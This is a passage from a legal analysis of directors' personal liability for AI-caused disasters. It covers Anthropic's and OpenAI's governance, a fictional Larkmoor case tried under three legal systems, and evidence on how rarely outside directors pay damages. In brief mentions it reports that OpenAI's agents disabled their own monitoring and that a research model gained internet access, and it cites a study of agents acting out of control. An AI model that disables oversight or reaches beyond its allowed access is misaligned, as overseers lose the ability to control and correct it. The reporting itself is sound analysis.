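A board committee on safety and risk helps oversee all this. Its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Blue Bell had no such committee when its ice cream killed people, and Boeing's board had none for airplane safety before its two crashes. Anthropic's committee would probably defeat a claim that its board had no system for hearing about safety.

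The committee also complicates a shareholder's claim. A Delaware shareholder can bypass the board only by showing that at least half of its members could not decide impartially whether to sue. Before the IPO, the board had seven seats, one of them vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). If an alarming test result reached only the two committee members, the other four directors would face little risk of liability, and a judge might well leave the decision to them. If it also reached the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and all three ignored it, half of the six directors would be at risk of liability, just enough for the shareholder to bypass the board.

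Directors who have to vote are in a different position. If they approve a risk report that in effect describes the model as dangerous but competitors' models as nearly as dangerous, they put their knowledge in writing. But they also make an informed decision, which Delaware judges rarely second-guess unless it breaks the law. Directors who leave the decision to management can point only to how well they monitored management.

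Sharma wants companies to decide in advance who can impose a pause and who can override one, and to record the reasons for an override before the release. He also suggests that boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay. If nobody has budgeted for a delay, the safety team will be arguing against people whose targets depend on the launch. The record of an override would probably be the most important document in any later lawsuit, because it would show whether the directors or executives had weighed the danger or ignored it.

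### The Trust, the founders and everyone else

The Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four current trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat is empty. As Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management, so they cannot order the company to withhold a model. Their main power is to choose and remove directors.

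The seven co-founders own a company that holds a single special share with 50.1% of the voting power on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. The share gives them no claim on profits, and it disappears if fewer than three founders remain in their company for 90 days. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote, the share follows the public's votes. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

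Public shareholders therefore cannot vote out a reckless board, and they would struggle to enforce the Trust's terms in court. To sue, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year, and must keep that stake throughout the litigation. The relevant shares exclude the founders' special share and any shares that trustees own. Anthropic put about 5% of the company, or 847 million shares, into a charitable fund, so it has roughly 17 billion shares in total. Even if only half of them counted, a 10% stake would have cost about $70 billion at the offer price.

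The trustees, the company and the founders' vehicle can each enforce the Trust's terms separately. Sharma notes that the 10% rule does not restrict every remedy. A shareholder with only a few shares can still bring an oversight claim against the directors, subject to Delaware's usual requirements.

### OpenAI's conditions, pauses and safety cases

OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, but it grew out of a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise charities. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed, with conditions, not to oppose its restructuring. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.

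A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can require precautions, up to halting a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair at the time of the agreement was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Under the conditions, the chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

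This gives OpenAI's committee more formal power over releases than Anthropic's seems to have, but holding that power does not necessarily mean bearing the liability. Kolter is not a director of the company, so he probably does not owe it the duty of oversight, and he answers instead to the nonprofit and the attorneys general. The company's directors do owe it that duty, and they could not easily argue that the committee's role relieved them of it.

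| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The Trust chooses a majority; the founders' share normally decides the rest | The nonprofit |
| Where the safety committee sits | On the company's board | On the nonprofit's board |
| Who can stop a release | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide | The company's management, or the committee over its objections |
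| Who can enforce the arrangement | Trustees, the company, the founders' vehicle and holders of 10% | Mainly the attorneys general and the nonprofit |

OpenAI then showed twice that it could pause training. On 18 August 2026, Axios reported a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. ABC News also reported in October on OpenAI's admission that its agents had disabled their own monitoring.

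In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model now has to pass one review before moving from research to staff use and another before release.

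The changes strengthen a future board's defence but also raise what is expected of it. Directors who read a safety case and questioned it would have good evidence of oversight. But after two pauses, nobody at OpenAI can claim that stopping is impracticable. The New Zealand judge who upheld Tony Gibson's conviction reasoned similarly that, because the port introduced safeguards so soon after the death, they had probably been available all along. A safety case also lists the evidence it depends on, so a lawyer can later check whether the directors noticed when that evidence no longer held.

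OpenAI has also allowed outside review. Along with Anthropic, Google and Meta, it took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk of AI agents acting out of control inside the companies that build them. No director of the four companies could later claim that the danger arose only outside the company.

### Warnings from the staff

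*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that many staff at the two companies doubted that their employers could ever safely release their strongest internal models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

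Some staff had already spoken publicly. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September, and Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) quotes his warning that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives". A colleague then put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. According to The State of AI, Coxon had joined for the company's safety reputation, and thought its safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving ahead.

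Opinions like these are weaker evidence than a test result, because employees disagree with one another and anonymous sources cannot be cross-examined. Star's non-executive directors escaped liability even though newspapers had linked its largest junket to organised crime. But those newspapers were writing about a business partner, while Axios was writing about the company's own models and people. The obvious response for a director is to ask management which models the staff meant and what the tests showed. Minutes recording that question and a substantive answer would protect her, and a board that had read the story and asked nothing would struggle to explain why. At large developers, the quarterly reports to directors that California's SB 53 requires should make the question easier to ask.

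### What public benefit status changes

Anthropic and OpenAI both say publicly that their legal form commits them to more than profit. Their directors do have to consider more than profit, but Delaware's statute makes the commitment hard to enforce.

Section 365 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which requires directors to balance shareholders' interests with the public's, also gives them a safe harbour. A director's balancing decision satisfies her duties if it is informed, disinterested and not one that every person of ordinary, sound judgment would reject. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict of interest who gets the balance wrong has not acted in bad faith for the purposes of the exculpation clause, so she will normally owe no damages.

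Section 367 limits who can sue over the balancing. Shareholders must own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a national exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's flotation therefore made its directors much easier to sue on this ground, since about 24,000 shares at the offer price would be enough. Until OpenAI lists, its shareholders will need the full 2%, which would have cost about $10 billion at its October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion. Neither threshold applies to an ordinary oversight claim.

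The safe harbour protects reckless decisions as well as cautious ones. If Anthropic's board delayed a profitable model for six months because of a worrying test, a shareholder who sued over the lost revenue would almost certainly lose. A shareholder who sued because an informed board had released the model despite the test would probably lose too. The second shareholder may have a stronger claim if the board never looked at the test, because the safe harbour covers decisions that balance interests, not failures to monitor.

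OpenAI's conditions could matter more here than the statute. If its directors may consider only the mission on safety questions, they cannot defend a dangerous release by pointing to revenue. A director who knowingly put money ahead of safety would be breaking the company's own rules, and Delaware judges treat that much more severely than poor judgment. Proving that motive would be difficult, because a board can nearly always say that it released a model to serve humanity.

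ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes experts who think Anthropic has wide leeway to decide what counts as benefiting society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit costs the company money. The few listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear firm Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic, and no Delaware court appears to have made directors pay for wrongly balancing profit and public benefit. Directors must also report to shareholders at least every two years on how the company has promoted its public benefit. In practice, these reports may constrain directors more than the balancing duty does, because shareholders can challenge a false or careless statement.

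### Why a frank prospectus protects its signatories

The prospectus creates a more immediate personal risk. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, investors misled by a registration statement can sue the company, the underwriters and everyone who was a director when it took effect, including directors who did not sign. The company has almost no defence if the statement was wrong. Directors have a due diligence defence, but they must prove it.

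The law requires her to investigate as carefully as a prudent person would in managing their own property. She doesn't have to investigate the parts an expert prepared, such as audited accounts, if she had no reason to doubt them. Experts don't usually write the risk factors, so directors have to investigate those. In *Escott v. BarChris*, a 1968 case about a builder of bowling alleys, a federal judge held liable outside directors who had joined the board shortly before the offering and relied on what the managers told them.

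In 2005, former outside directors of WorldCom, a telecoms company that collapsed after an accounting fraud, agreed to pay more than $20 million of their own money to settle investors' claims under this section over the company's bond offerings. This was unusual, since insurance normally covers such settlements. But a Delaware charter cannot excuse directors from liability under federal law, and the Securities and Exchange Commission regards a company's promise to reimburse them for that liability as contrary to public policy.

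A buyer can claim the price she paid, up to the offer price, minus the share's value when she sues or, if she sold it before suing, the price she sold it for. Suppose someone bought an Anthropic share for $95 on the first day and it had fallen to $50 by the time she sued. She could claim $33, the difference between the $83 offer price and $50. If all 1.127 billion shares in the offering had the same loss, the total would be about $37 billion. The company and the directors could reduce that total by proving that something other than the misstatement caused the fall. An outside director who did not knowingly mislead anyone would owe only a portion of the damages based on her responsibility.

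Not every investor can use the section. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies bought a further $26 billion of shares at the same price, but in an unregistered private placement (Anthropic, 2026). People who buy later in the open market must trace their shares to the registered offering, which gets harder once insiders' unregistered shares start trading.

Frank warnings help directors because investors can't complain of a risk that the prospectus disclosed. Vague warnings help much less, and a warning that something "could" happen can mislead investors if it has already happened. In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers California let investors sue Facebook for warning that outsiders might misuse its users' data when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. They sued under a different securities law, but the same reasoning applies. Anthropic's lawyers seem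 to have had this problem in mind when the company admitted that people "have" circumvented its safeguards.

The staff's fears are harder for Anthropic to answer. The Axios story appeared six days after the registration statement took effect, so many of those employees probably already had doubts when it did. In the October filing, Anthropic said that people inside the company, among others, had concerns about "sufficiently advanced" AI. An investor might argue that this described a future danger, while staff were worried about models that already existed. Anthropic could reply that its employees disagreed with one another, that it had disclosed serious dangers in existing models, and that investors who read 90 pages of risks were not expecting safety. Much would depend on the final prospectus and on what the directors had asked about the internal models before 18 November.

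Section 11 protects investors, not the victims of a disaster. A buyer must sue within a year of when she discovered the misstatement or should have discovered it, and no later than three years after the offering, so claims over Anthropic's flotation will expire around November 2029. OpenAI's directors do not face this liability yet, because its draft filing has not become an effective registration statement. Once it does, investors will be able to sue them personally over how it describes the two pauses, the agents that disabled their monitoring and the doubts of OpenAI's own staff.

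## A hypothetical AI disaster tried under three laws

No court has yet decided whether directors are liable for a disaster that an AI model helped to cause. An invented case can show where such a claim would probably succeed and where it would fail. The law below is real, but the company, its people, the events and the figures are fictional.

### The Larkmoor case

Larkmoor trains frontier models in California, and its shares are worth $1.5 trillion. Its nine directors are the chief executive and eight non-executives, one of whom is a professor of machine learning. In March its safety staff send every director an eleven-page memo about a model that is nearly ready for release. They have found that the model can help a small group of criminals attack hospital computer systems, and that users can get around its safeguards. They put the chance of an attack that kills many people at 0.5%. They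 ask for a three-month delay to improve the safeguards, which would cost $1 billion and cut the chance to 0.1%.

The chief executive tells the board that the staff are overcautious and that a rival will release a similar model within weeks. The directors discuss the memo for twenty minutes, and nobody asks the people who wrote it to attend. One director argues for the delay, but the other eight approve the release. The minutes state only that the board "noted" the memo. Larkmoor promises in its published safety framework to "consider" such risks, so the release breaks no law.

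In August a criminal gang uses the model to shut down several hospital networks, and 400 people die. Governments suspend the model, customers leave, families sue, and Larkmoor loses $750 billion, half its value.

Now suppose that Larkmoor is an Australian company, then an English one, then a Delaware corporation, with everything else the same.

### Foreseeable harm and a board that knew

In Australia, ASIC would have little trouble proving that the risk was foreseeable. In the Federal Court's 2016 Storm Financial judgment, Justice Edelman quoted a High Court ruling that a risk can be foreseeable even if it is "extremely unlikely to occur". A one-in-200 risk that the company's own experts had put in writing would meet that standard.

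The harm must also be to Larkmoor itself, and the Storm case suggests how deaths in a hospital could count. Storm advised retired or nearly retired people to borrow against their homes and invest the money in share funds. The appeal ruling, the Federal Court of Australia's *Cassimatis v Australian Securities and Investments Commission* (2020), describes 11 clients with little income and little or no prospect of recovering from a large loss. One couple went from having no substantial debt to owing so much that neither could retire. The clients bore those losses, but the trial judge found that Storm's unlawful advice had also endangered its own licence and existence. In July, the Federal Court of Australia (2026) took a similar view of Larry Dawson, a director whose lack of oversight had exposed his company to penalty proceedings and investors' claims.

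Storm and Dawson's company had broken the law, and Larkmoor has not. This would help Larkmoor's directors but not clear them, because Edelman wrote that section 180(1) does not depend on any breach by the company. In England, ClientEarth used evidence much less specific than the memo to establish, for the purposes of its application, that Shell's climate risk was foreseeable.

A written warning does not always prove that a disaster was foreseeable, though. In 2022, in a case brought by 48 shareholders (Fortune, 2022), a Japanese court ordered four former heads of Tokyo Electric Power, which ran the Fukushima nuclear plant, to pay 13.32 trillion yen (about $97 billion) for failing to prepare for a tsunami. The Tokyo High Court overturned the order in June 2025. A 2002 government assessment had pointed to a possible tsunami of up to 15.6 metres, but the judges found that the 2011 tsunami was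 not foreseeable, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025).

Larkmoor's directors would argue that a 0.5% estimate for something that has never happened is just as speculative. They would have a point about the number, but the danger itself would be harder to dismiss because staff had tested the model and seen people get past its safeguards.

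Star's outside directors escaped liability because their managers had told them too little, but all nine of Larkmoor's directors received the memo. In Australia, directors lose the right to rely on managers' reassurance once there is a red flag, so Larkmoor's directors should have questioned the memo's writers before dismissing them as overcautious. English law also considers each director's own expertise, so it would hold the professor to a higher standard than the others.

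The directors' knowledge is harder to prove in Delaware. The memo proves that they knew of the danger, but shareholders would also have to show that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty.

### Was it a breach to approve the release?

An Australian judge would weigh the risk to Larkmoor against the benefits of the release and the difficulty of reducing the risk. ASIC's best argument would be that the difficulty was small enough to make a delay worthwhile on commercial grounds alone. If the directors had assumed that a disaster would halve the company's value, a delay that cut the chance of one from 0.5% to 0.1% would have been worth $3 billion to Larkmoor (0.4% of $750 billion) and cost $1 billion. ASIC should argue only for the delay, because in the Star case it lost several claims by insisting that a reasonable director would have taken more drastic steps.

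Ashurst's *When Management Fails the Board*, a law firm's note on the Star ruling, reports that the judge expected more diligence from directors of a high-risk business. A company whose product can help people attack hospitals should count as one. But the judge also criticised ASIC for relying on hindsight, so ASIC could not treat the 400 deaths as proof that the board had decided badly. It would have to base its case on what the directors knew in March.

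The directors would plead the business judgment rule. They would have a better chance than Star's chief executive, Bekier, who had made no decision that the rule could protect. But they would have to prove that they had informed themselves as far as they reasonably thought appropriate, which would be difficult because they spent twenty minutes on a memo about mass deaths without its authors in the room. ASIC would probably win against the eight directors who approved the release. The ninth should be safe, because courts assess each director's conduct separately and she had argued for the delay.

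English judges apply a similar standard of care but are reluctant to second-guess how a board weighs commercial considerations. A claim against Larkmoor's directors would still avoid several of the weaknesses in ClientEarth's case against Shell. It would concern a single past decision that cost the company money, and the expert evidence would come from the company's own staff. A judge might well find that no reasonable board would have approved the release without questioning those staff. If the directors had questioned them at length and still approved it, the claim would probably fail.

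In Delaware, the shareholders' suit would probably fail on the facts as they stand. A judge might call the twenty-minute discussion grossly negligent, but Larkmoor's charter has the usual exculpation clause, so shareholders would have to prove bad faith. The memo reached the board, which suggests that the company had a working reporting system, and the directors discussed it and voted. Their lawyers would argue that the release was a business decision, and a bad business decision alone does not make directors disloyal.

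Shareholders could reply by citing the Stanford Law School post on self-improving AI, where the strongest case for bad faith is one in which directors ignore a specific warning and go ahead without adequate controls. Larkmoor's directors did something close to that. But unlike Blue Bell and Boeing, Larkmoor is not accused of breaking any law.

The Delaware claim would look much stronger if Larkmoor had promised in its framework not to release any model whose safeguards failed in more than 2% of tests, and the memo had reported a failure rate of 6%. The release would then have broken California's SB 53, and the eight directors would have knowingly approved the violation, which a corporate charter cannot excuse.

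### Did the decision cause the loss?

ASIC could win a penalty without proving any loss, as it did in the Star case. But anyone who wanted the directors to repay Larkmoor's $750 billion would have to prove causation in all three jurisdictions.

The staff estimated that the delay would have cut the chance of disaster from 0.5% to 0.1%, preventing four out of five such disasters. That would seem to be enough in a civil court, which requires only that something be more likely than not. But the directors would argue that the gang could have used the rival's model a few weeks later with the same result, a possibility the staff's figures leave out. The outcome might then depend on how similar the two models were.

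The directors would also blame the gang. In the SolarWinds case, the Delaware judge doubted that shareholders could hold a board responsible for a crime by outsiders. Larkmoor's board is in a worse position than SolarWinds' board, because the staff had warned it about this kind of crime.

The size of the loss would be harder to prove than its cause. Part of the fall in Larkmoor's value might come from new laws or a general loss of confidence in AI, which would have hurt every developer. In the Star penalty judgment, Lee was cautious about ASIC's attempt to use a public inquiry's report to show how much damage the two executives had done, because the inquiry had covered far more than their breaches. A public inquiry would surely follow 400 deaths, and it would probably criticise regulators and the hospitals' own security as well as Larkmoor's board.

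### Who sues, and who pays

In Australia, ASIC would sue for fines and bans. If the fines were like Bekier's, the eight directors would pay less than A$6 million in total for a decision that preceded a $750 billion loss.

Shareholder support would not protect the directors under Australian law. The couple who ran Storm also owned it, and they argued that the owners of a solvent company may take any risk, however foolhardy. Edelman accepted that companies exist partly to take risks, but held that shareholders can neither authorise a breach of section 180(1) in advance nor forgive it afterwards. In England, shareholders can forgive a careless director by a vote that excludes the directors involved, and a judge must then refuse permission for a derivative claim. But investors who had just lost half their money would probably not vote to forgive.

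In England, the most likely claimant is Larkmoor itself, under a new board, as when the Polish company Enea sued its former directors. The directors could owe the company far more in damages than they own. In practice, the company would collect whatever their insurance covered and perhaps some of their savings.

A Delaware judge would still trust Larkmoor's board to decide whether to sue over carelessness, even though eight of its nine directors approved the release, because the charter protects them from having to pay. A shareholder could sue without the board's consent only in the version where the directors knowingly approved a breach of law, and that case would probably settle. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to *Boeing board members will have to face lawsuit over 737 Max crashes* (Feeley and Johnsson, 2021). The directors' insurers later paid the company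 $237.5 million, about 1.2% of that. The same share of Larkmoor's loss would be about $9 billion, far more than directors' policies normally cover.

| | Australia | England | Delaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was harm to the company foreseeable? | Yes | Yes | Probably, but foreseeability is not enough |
| Did the directors know? | Yes | Yes | They knew of the danger, but perhaps not that they were neglecting a duty |
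| Did they breach the standard? | Probably | Arguably | Not in a way that costs them money, unless the release broke the law |
| Must the claimant prove that the breach caused the loss? | Not if ASIC sues for a penalty | Yes | Yes, to win damages |
| Who is likely to sue? | ASIC | The company, under a new board | A shareholder |
| Who is likely to pay? | The directors, perhaps with insurers' help | Mostly insurers | Insurers, if anyone |

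The families of the dead would receive nothing from any of these lawsuits. They would have to sue Larkmoor, which could easily afford to pay them.

### What the board would have to show

Larkmoor's directors had an explicit warning and almost no evidence that they had taken it seriously. Decided cases suggest what they would have needed:

1. Regular safety reports to the board. Blue Bell's directors were exposed because managers had no obligation to report to them on food safety, and Boeing's directors won in 2026 partly because they discussed airplane safety at every meeting. One memo just before a vote is much weaker evidence.
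2. Written limits on acceptable risk, which the company then keeps to. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v FIIG Securities Limited* (2026), a financial firm admitted that it had failed to maintain adequate cybersecurity. Lawyers Weekly reports that FIIG had identified the risk in its own framework but had not run the controls it required. Those controls would have cost about A$1.2 million, roughly half the A$2.5 million penalty. FIIG's directors were not defendants, but a lawyer could make the same comparison against a board.
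3. Power to stop a release. The couple who ran Storm had what the trial judge called "extraordinary" control over the company, and he held that a reasonable director in their position would have taken precautions against bad advice to vulnerable clients. Directors who can stop a release should expect a judge to ask why they did not. Leaving the decision to the chief executive is no escape in Australia, because directors cannot delegate an important matter that belongs to the board.
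4. Independent review that the board acts on. In *Hughes v. Hu*, a 2020 Delaware case, the audit committee of Kandi Technologies, a maker of electric vehicle parts, had received years of warnings from its auditors and done too little about them. The Stanford post describes how the judge refused to treat the "trappings of oversight" as protection.
5. Recorded reasons for overriding a warning. According to Mallesons, Australian courts presume that signed minutes are accurate unless someone proves otherwise, and the judge in the Star case relied on them repeatedly. Larkmoor's minutes would show only that the directors "noted" the memo. They would have to explain their reasons years later, under cross-examination, or say nothing.
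6. Follow-up. The board of AmerisourceBergen, a drug distributor, received years of warnings about an illegal repackaging business, including a subpoena from the Department of Justice, and failed to act. The company eventually paid penalties of $885 million, and a Delaware judge let the shareholders' claim proceed. After the release, Larkmoor's directors should have asked how often users were getting past the safeguards.

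The same record would protect directors to different degrees in each place. In Delaware, a board that had made an honest attempt at the first and last items would probably be safe, though a written limit could hurt the board if the company exceeded it. An Australian court would look more closely at what the directors did with the information, and a safety prosecutor there would also want proof that the precautions worked.

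All the items concern how a board reaches and checks its decisions. A board could have all six on file and still approve a release that most people outside the company would oppose.

### Why a duty to the company undercounts catastrophe

Suppose the hospital attack never happened and Larkmoor is still worth $1.5 trillion. Its next model would earn $30 billion but has a 0.5% chance of causing a far worse disaster, and this time the staff know of no way to reduce that risk.

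The company can lose at most its entire value of $1.5 trillion, so a 0.5% chance of disaster gives it an expected loss of $7.5 billion. The release is worth four times that, and directors who thought only of the company would approve it. But if the disaster would cost society $10 trillion, the expected loss is $50 billion, which is more than the release is worth, and the release is a mistake.

| | Larkmoor | Society |
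|---|---|---|
| Gain from the release | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Loss if the disaster happens | $1.5 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Expected loss at a 0.5% chance | $7.5 billion | $50 billion |
| Expected result | $22.5 billion gain | $20 billion loss |
| Chance of disaster at which the release stops being worthwhile | 2% | 0.3% |

Whenever the chance of disaster is between 0.3% and 2%, directors who serve the company faithfully will approve releases that society should refuse. A worse disaster widens that range. If the disaster cost $100 trillion, society's expected loss would rise to $500 billion, while Larkmoor's would stay at $7.5 billion because the smaller disaster would already wipe out the company.

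The comparison is a little unfair to Larkmoor, since its customers would also gain from the model. If they and everyone else gained more than $20 billion on top of the company's $30 billion, the release would be right for society too. That is quite likely for an ordinary product. But the cost of a catastrophe has no comparable ceiling, so a large enough disaster would outweigh the benefits to customers.

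Directors could not rely on this calculation in every court. Edelman wrote that judges should not weigh a company's risks and benefits as if they had a common measure. In the same judgment, he recognised that a company has an interest in obeying the law. That interest would stop a board from treating the deaths as an acceptable expense if the release were illegal, but it would restrain the board much less if the release were legal.

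Edelman also left open whether section 180(1) contains a separate duty to the public, which could change the calculation completely. The wording gives some support to that reading because it covers all of a director's powers and duties, not only those owed to the company. So does another section, which lets anyone whose interests are affected by a breach seek an injunction. But courts had long assumed that the duty was owed to the company, and directors would struggle to know what the law expected if they had to serve the public even against the company's interests. Edelman did not need to decide the question and proceeded on the basis that harm to the company was necessary.

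In 2024 Laster, the Delaware judge in the McDonald's case, dismissed a claim that Meta's directors should have protected shareholders' investments in other companies. He held that directors serve shareholders as investors in that particular company and need not protect their other investments. Under that ruling, Larkmoor's directors would have no duty to protect the rest of their shareholders' portfolios, even though many of the largest shareholders would be funds that own a slice of the entire stock market and a $10 trillion disaster would wipe out much of what else they own.

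### Does public benefit status close the gap?

If Larkmoor were a Delaware public benefit corporation, its directors could take society's $50 billion into account. But the statute's safe harbour would probably protect them whether they gave up the $30 billion or went ahead.

The first substantial ruling on how far the statute protects directors came on 29 July 2026. The case concerned MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students (Glover and Korn, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors*). MPower was running out of cash, and a committee of its directors accepted a rescue that let two lenders convert their loans into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in 2021, giving them about 85% of the company. Holders of more than half the shares had asked for a vote on the deal but did not get one.

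Vice Chancellor Cook dismissed the claims against the directors under the safe harbour. The safe harbour does not cover a decision that every person of sound judgment would reject, but Cook treated that exception as a test for waste, which a shareholder can meet only if the company got nothing at all in return. MPower had received money it badly needed, and Larkmoor would receive $30 billion.

A Larkmoor shareholder would therefore have to argue that the directors were not properly informed, which would also take the directors outside the safe harbour. Cook suggested that, even under stricter review, shareholders might have to show that directors had failed to inform themselves about all three interests they must balance. Read literally, this would protect a board that had studied the revenue carefully but never asked how many people might die. The suggestion was not necessary to the decision,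 and the shareholders had made several damaging concessions, so a later judge could well take a different view. Glover and Korn advise boards to record how they weighed each interest.

OpenAI's ban on weighing shareholders' money in safety decisions goes further than the statute. Under the company's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the ban also covers decisions connected with the nonprofit's safety committee. In the Larkmoor example, directors would have to disregard the company's $30 billion and consider only the mission of benefiting humanity.

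That would close much of the gap if the directors followed the rule and someone enforced it. But the directors could still conclude in good faith that the model would do humanity more good than harm, and the nonprofit and the attorneys general are best placed to challenge them. When OpenAI restructured, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen said the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

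### When nobody is left to sue

The directors could still be held liable if Larkmoor went bankrupt. Storm went into administration in January 2009, and ASIC still won its case against the couple who ran it, although the court eventually fined them only A$70,000 each. A liquidator, who takes over a failed company on behalf of its creditors, can also sue its former directors. Larkmoor's creditors would include victims with claims against it.

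Directors must consider the interests of creditors when a company is insolvent or close to it. This duty did not cover the victims when Larkmoor's board voted, because the company was worth $1.5 trillion and nobody yet had a claim against it. By the time the victims became creditors, it would be too late for the directors to protect them.

The liquidator would also find little to collect. In the $10 trillion disaster, the damage would exceed everything Larkmoor ever had by at least $8.5 trillion, and the directors' insurance and savings would cover almost none of that gap. The Japanese judgment against the four Tokyo Electric executives, at more than $24 billion each, was far more than any of them could have paid.

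A large enough catastrophe would prevent any lawsuit. Every claim in the Larkmoor case depends on working courts, a regulator or shareholders with the time to sue, and solvent insurers. If a disaster killed much of the population or brought down governments, those institutions might not survive, and neither might the directors. The legal threat to directors stops growing once the damages exceed what they and their insurers can pay, and it disappears if nobody is left to enforce the law.

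A court could deal with a risk of that size only before the disaster happened. ASIC and workplace safety prosecutors can both act on the danger alone. If one of Larkmoor's safety staff had sent ASIC the memo the week after the vote, ASIC could in principle have sued the eight directors while the hospitals were still running. But it would have had to persuade a judge that the breach was serious before anything had gone wrong, when the company could point to $30 billion in expected earnings.

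## Would personal liability change what AI companies do

Larkmoor's directors would face legal action only after 400 people had died. The public would gain more if fear of a lawsuit led them to agree to the three-month delay. No one has yet brought such a lawsuit over AI safety, so the evidence on whether that fear changes directors' decisions comes from other fields, mainly banking, accounting and pollution.

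### What directors have to fear

A director may have bigger worries than losing money. A court can ban her from managing companies. Recruiters told Star's former chief executive that ASIC's case had ended his prospects of a senior job. She may also spend years handing over documents and preparing for cross-examination about one meeting. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006), a study of American public companies, concluded that the main threats to outside directors who perform badly are lost time, aggravation and damage to their reputations.

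Non-executive directors also have less to gain from a risky release than founders do. A founder may make billions from launching first, while a non-executive with a modest stake makes little and could still be held personally liable if people die. Personal liability therefore gives non-executives a selfish reason to ask for a delay.

Liability could also make directors more likely to listen to safety staff. A researcher who asks for three more months of testing is asking the company to give up revenue. If the company's lawyer warns directors that they may be personally liable for ignoring the request, they have a reason of their own to meet with the researcher. Something like this happened with climate change in Australia, where boards began training directors and recording their discussions even though no court had penalised anyone.

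### How rarely outside directors pay

Black and his co-authors searched court rulings, news reports and regulators' announcements from 1980 to 2005, and interviewed insurers, brokers and senior lawyers at 91 law firms. They found only thirteen cases in which outside directors had paid damages or legal costs that no one else covered. Ten of those involved failures of oversight. For comparison, investors filed 3,239 federal securities cases against public companies between 1991 and 2004.

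Only one of the thirteen payments followed a trial, in the case against the directors of Trans Union. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled against them in 1985 because they had sold the company without informing themselves properly. The buyer reportedly covered the damages that insurance did not, and asked each director to give $135,000 to charity. The chief executive paid that for several of them.

*How Protective Is D&O Insurance in Securities Class Actions?* (Klausner, Hegland and Goforth, 2013) examined class actions that investors filed between 2006 and 2010. No outside director had paid anything in the 253 cases that had settled, though 18% of cases were still open. Insurers had paid the whole settlement in 58% of cases. Among cases from 2000 to 2005, outside directors contributed to 13 of 660 settlements, or 2%. That is more than the earlier count would suggest, perhaps because some of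 those cases settled after 2005. *Liability Risk for Outside Directors*, a cross-border analysis, finds that outside directors seldom pay in other countries either, though the laws there differ greatly.

Black and colleagues did identify one dangerous combination, a "perfect storm" in which the company is insolvent, the likely damages exceed its insurance, investors have a strong claim (usually under section 11 of the Securities Act), and the directors most at fault have enough money to be worth pursuing. WorldCom and Enron fitted this pattern or came close. So did Peregrine Systems, a software company that went bankrupt. Its outside directors agreed to a $55.75 million settlement and probably paid part of it themselves, according to The D&O Diary's *Court Approves Outside Directors Massive Settlement in Peregrine Systems Securities Suit* (2009).

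At a frontier developer worth more than a trillion dollars, only an enormous disaster would create the combination of conditions in which directors could lose their savings. They would therefore face the greatest personal risk after the kind of event that the law most needs to prevent. Even then, investors would have to prove that the prospectus misled them.

Regulators penalise individuals much more often than shareholder lawsuits do. Klausner and his co-authors compared 65 pairs of cases in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission and private investors pursued the same people for the same conduct. The commission imposed fines or bans in 60. An officer paid anything towards the investors' settlement in only five of those 60. This favours the Australian system, in which the regulator, ASIC, sues directors itself. It also suggests that Delaware's oversight duty will deter AI boards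 only weakly, because shareholders have to enforce it.

### Insurers start to exclude AI

Insurance explains much of this record, and some insurers no longer want to cover AI. Irvin and colleagues had found no standard exclusion for claims that directors relied on AI improperly. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an exclusion that National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* describes as the first "absolute" AI exclusion.

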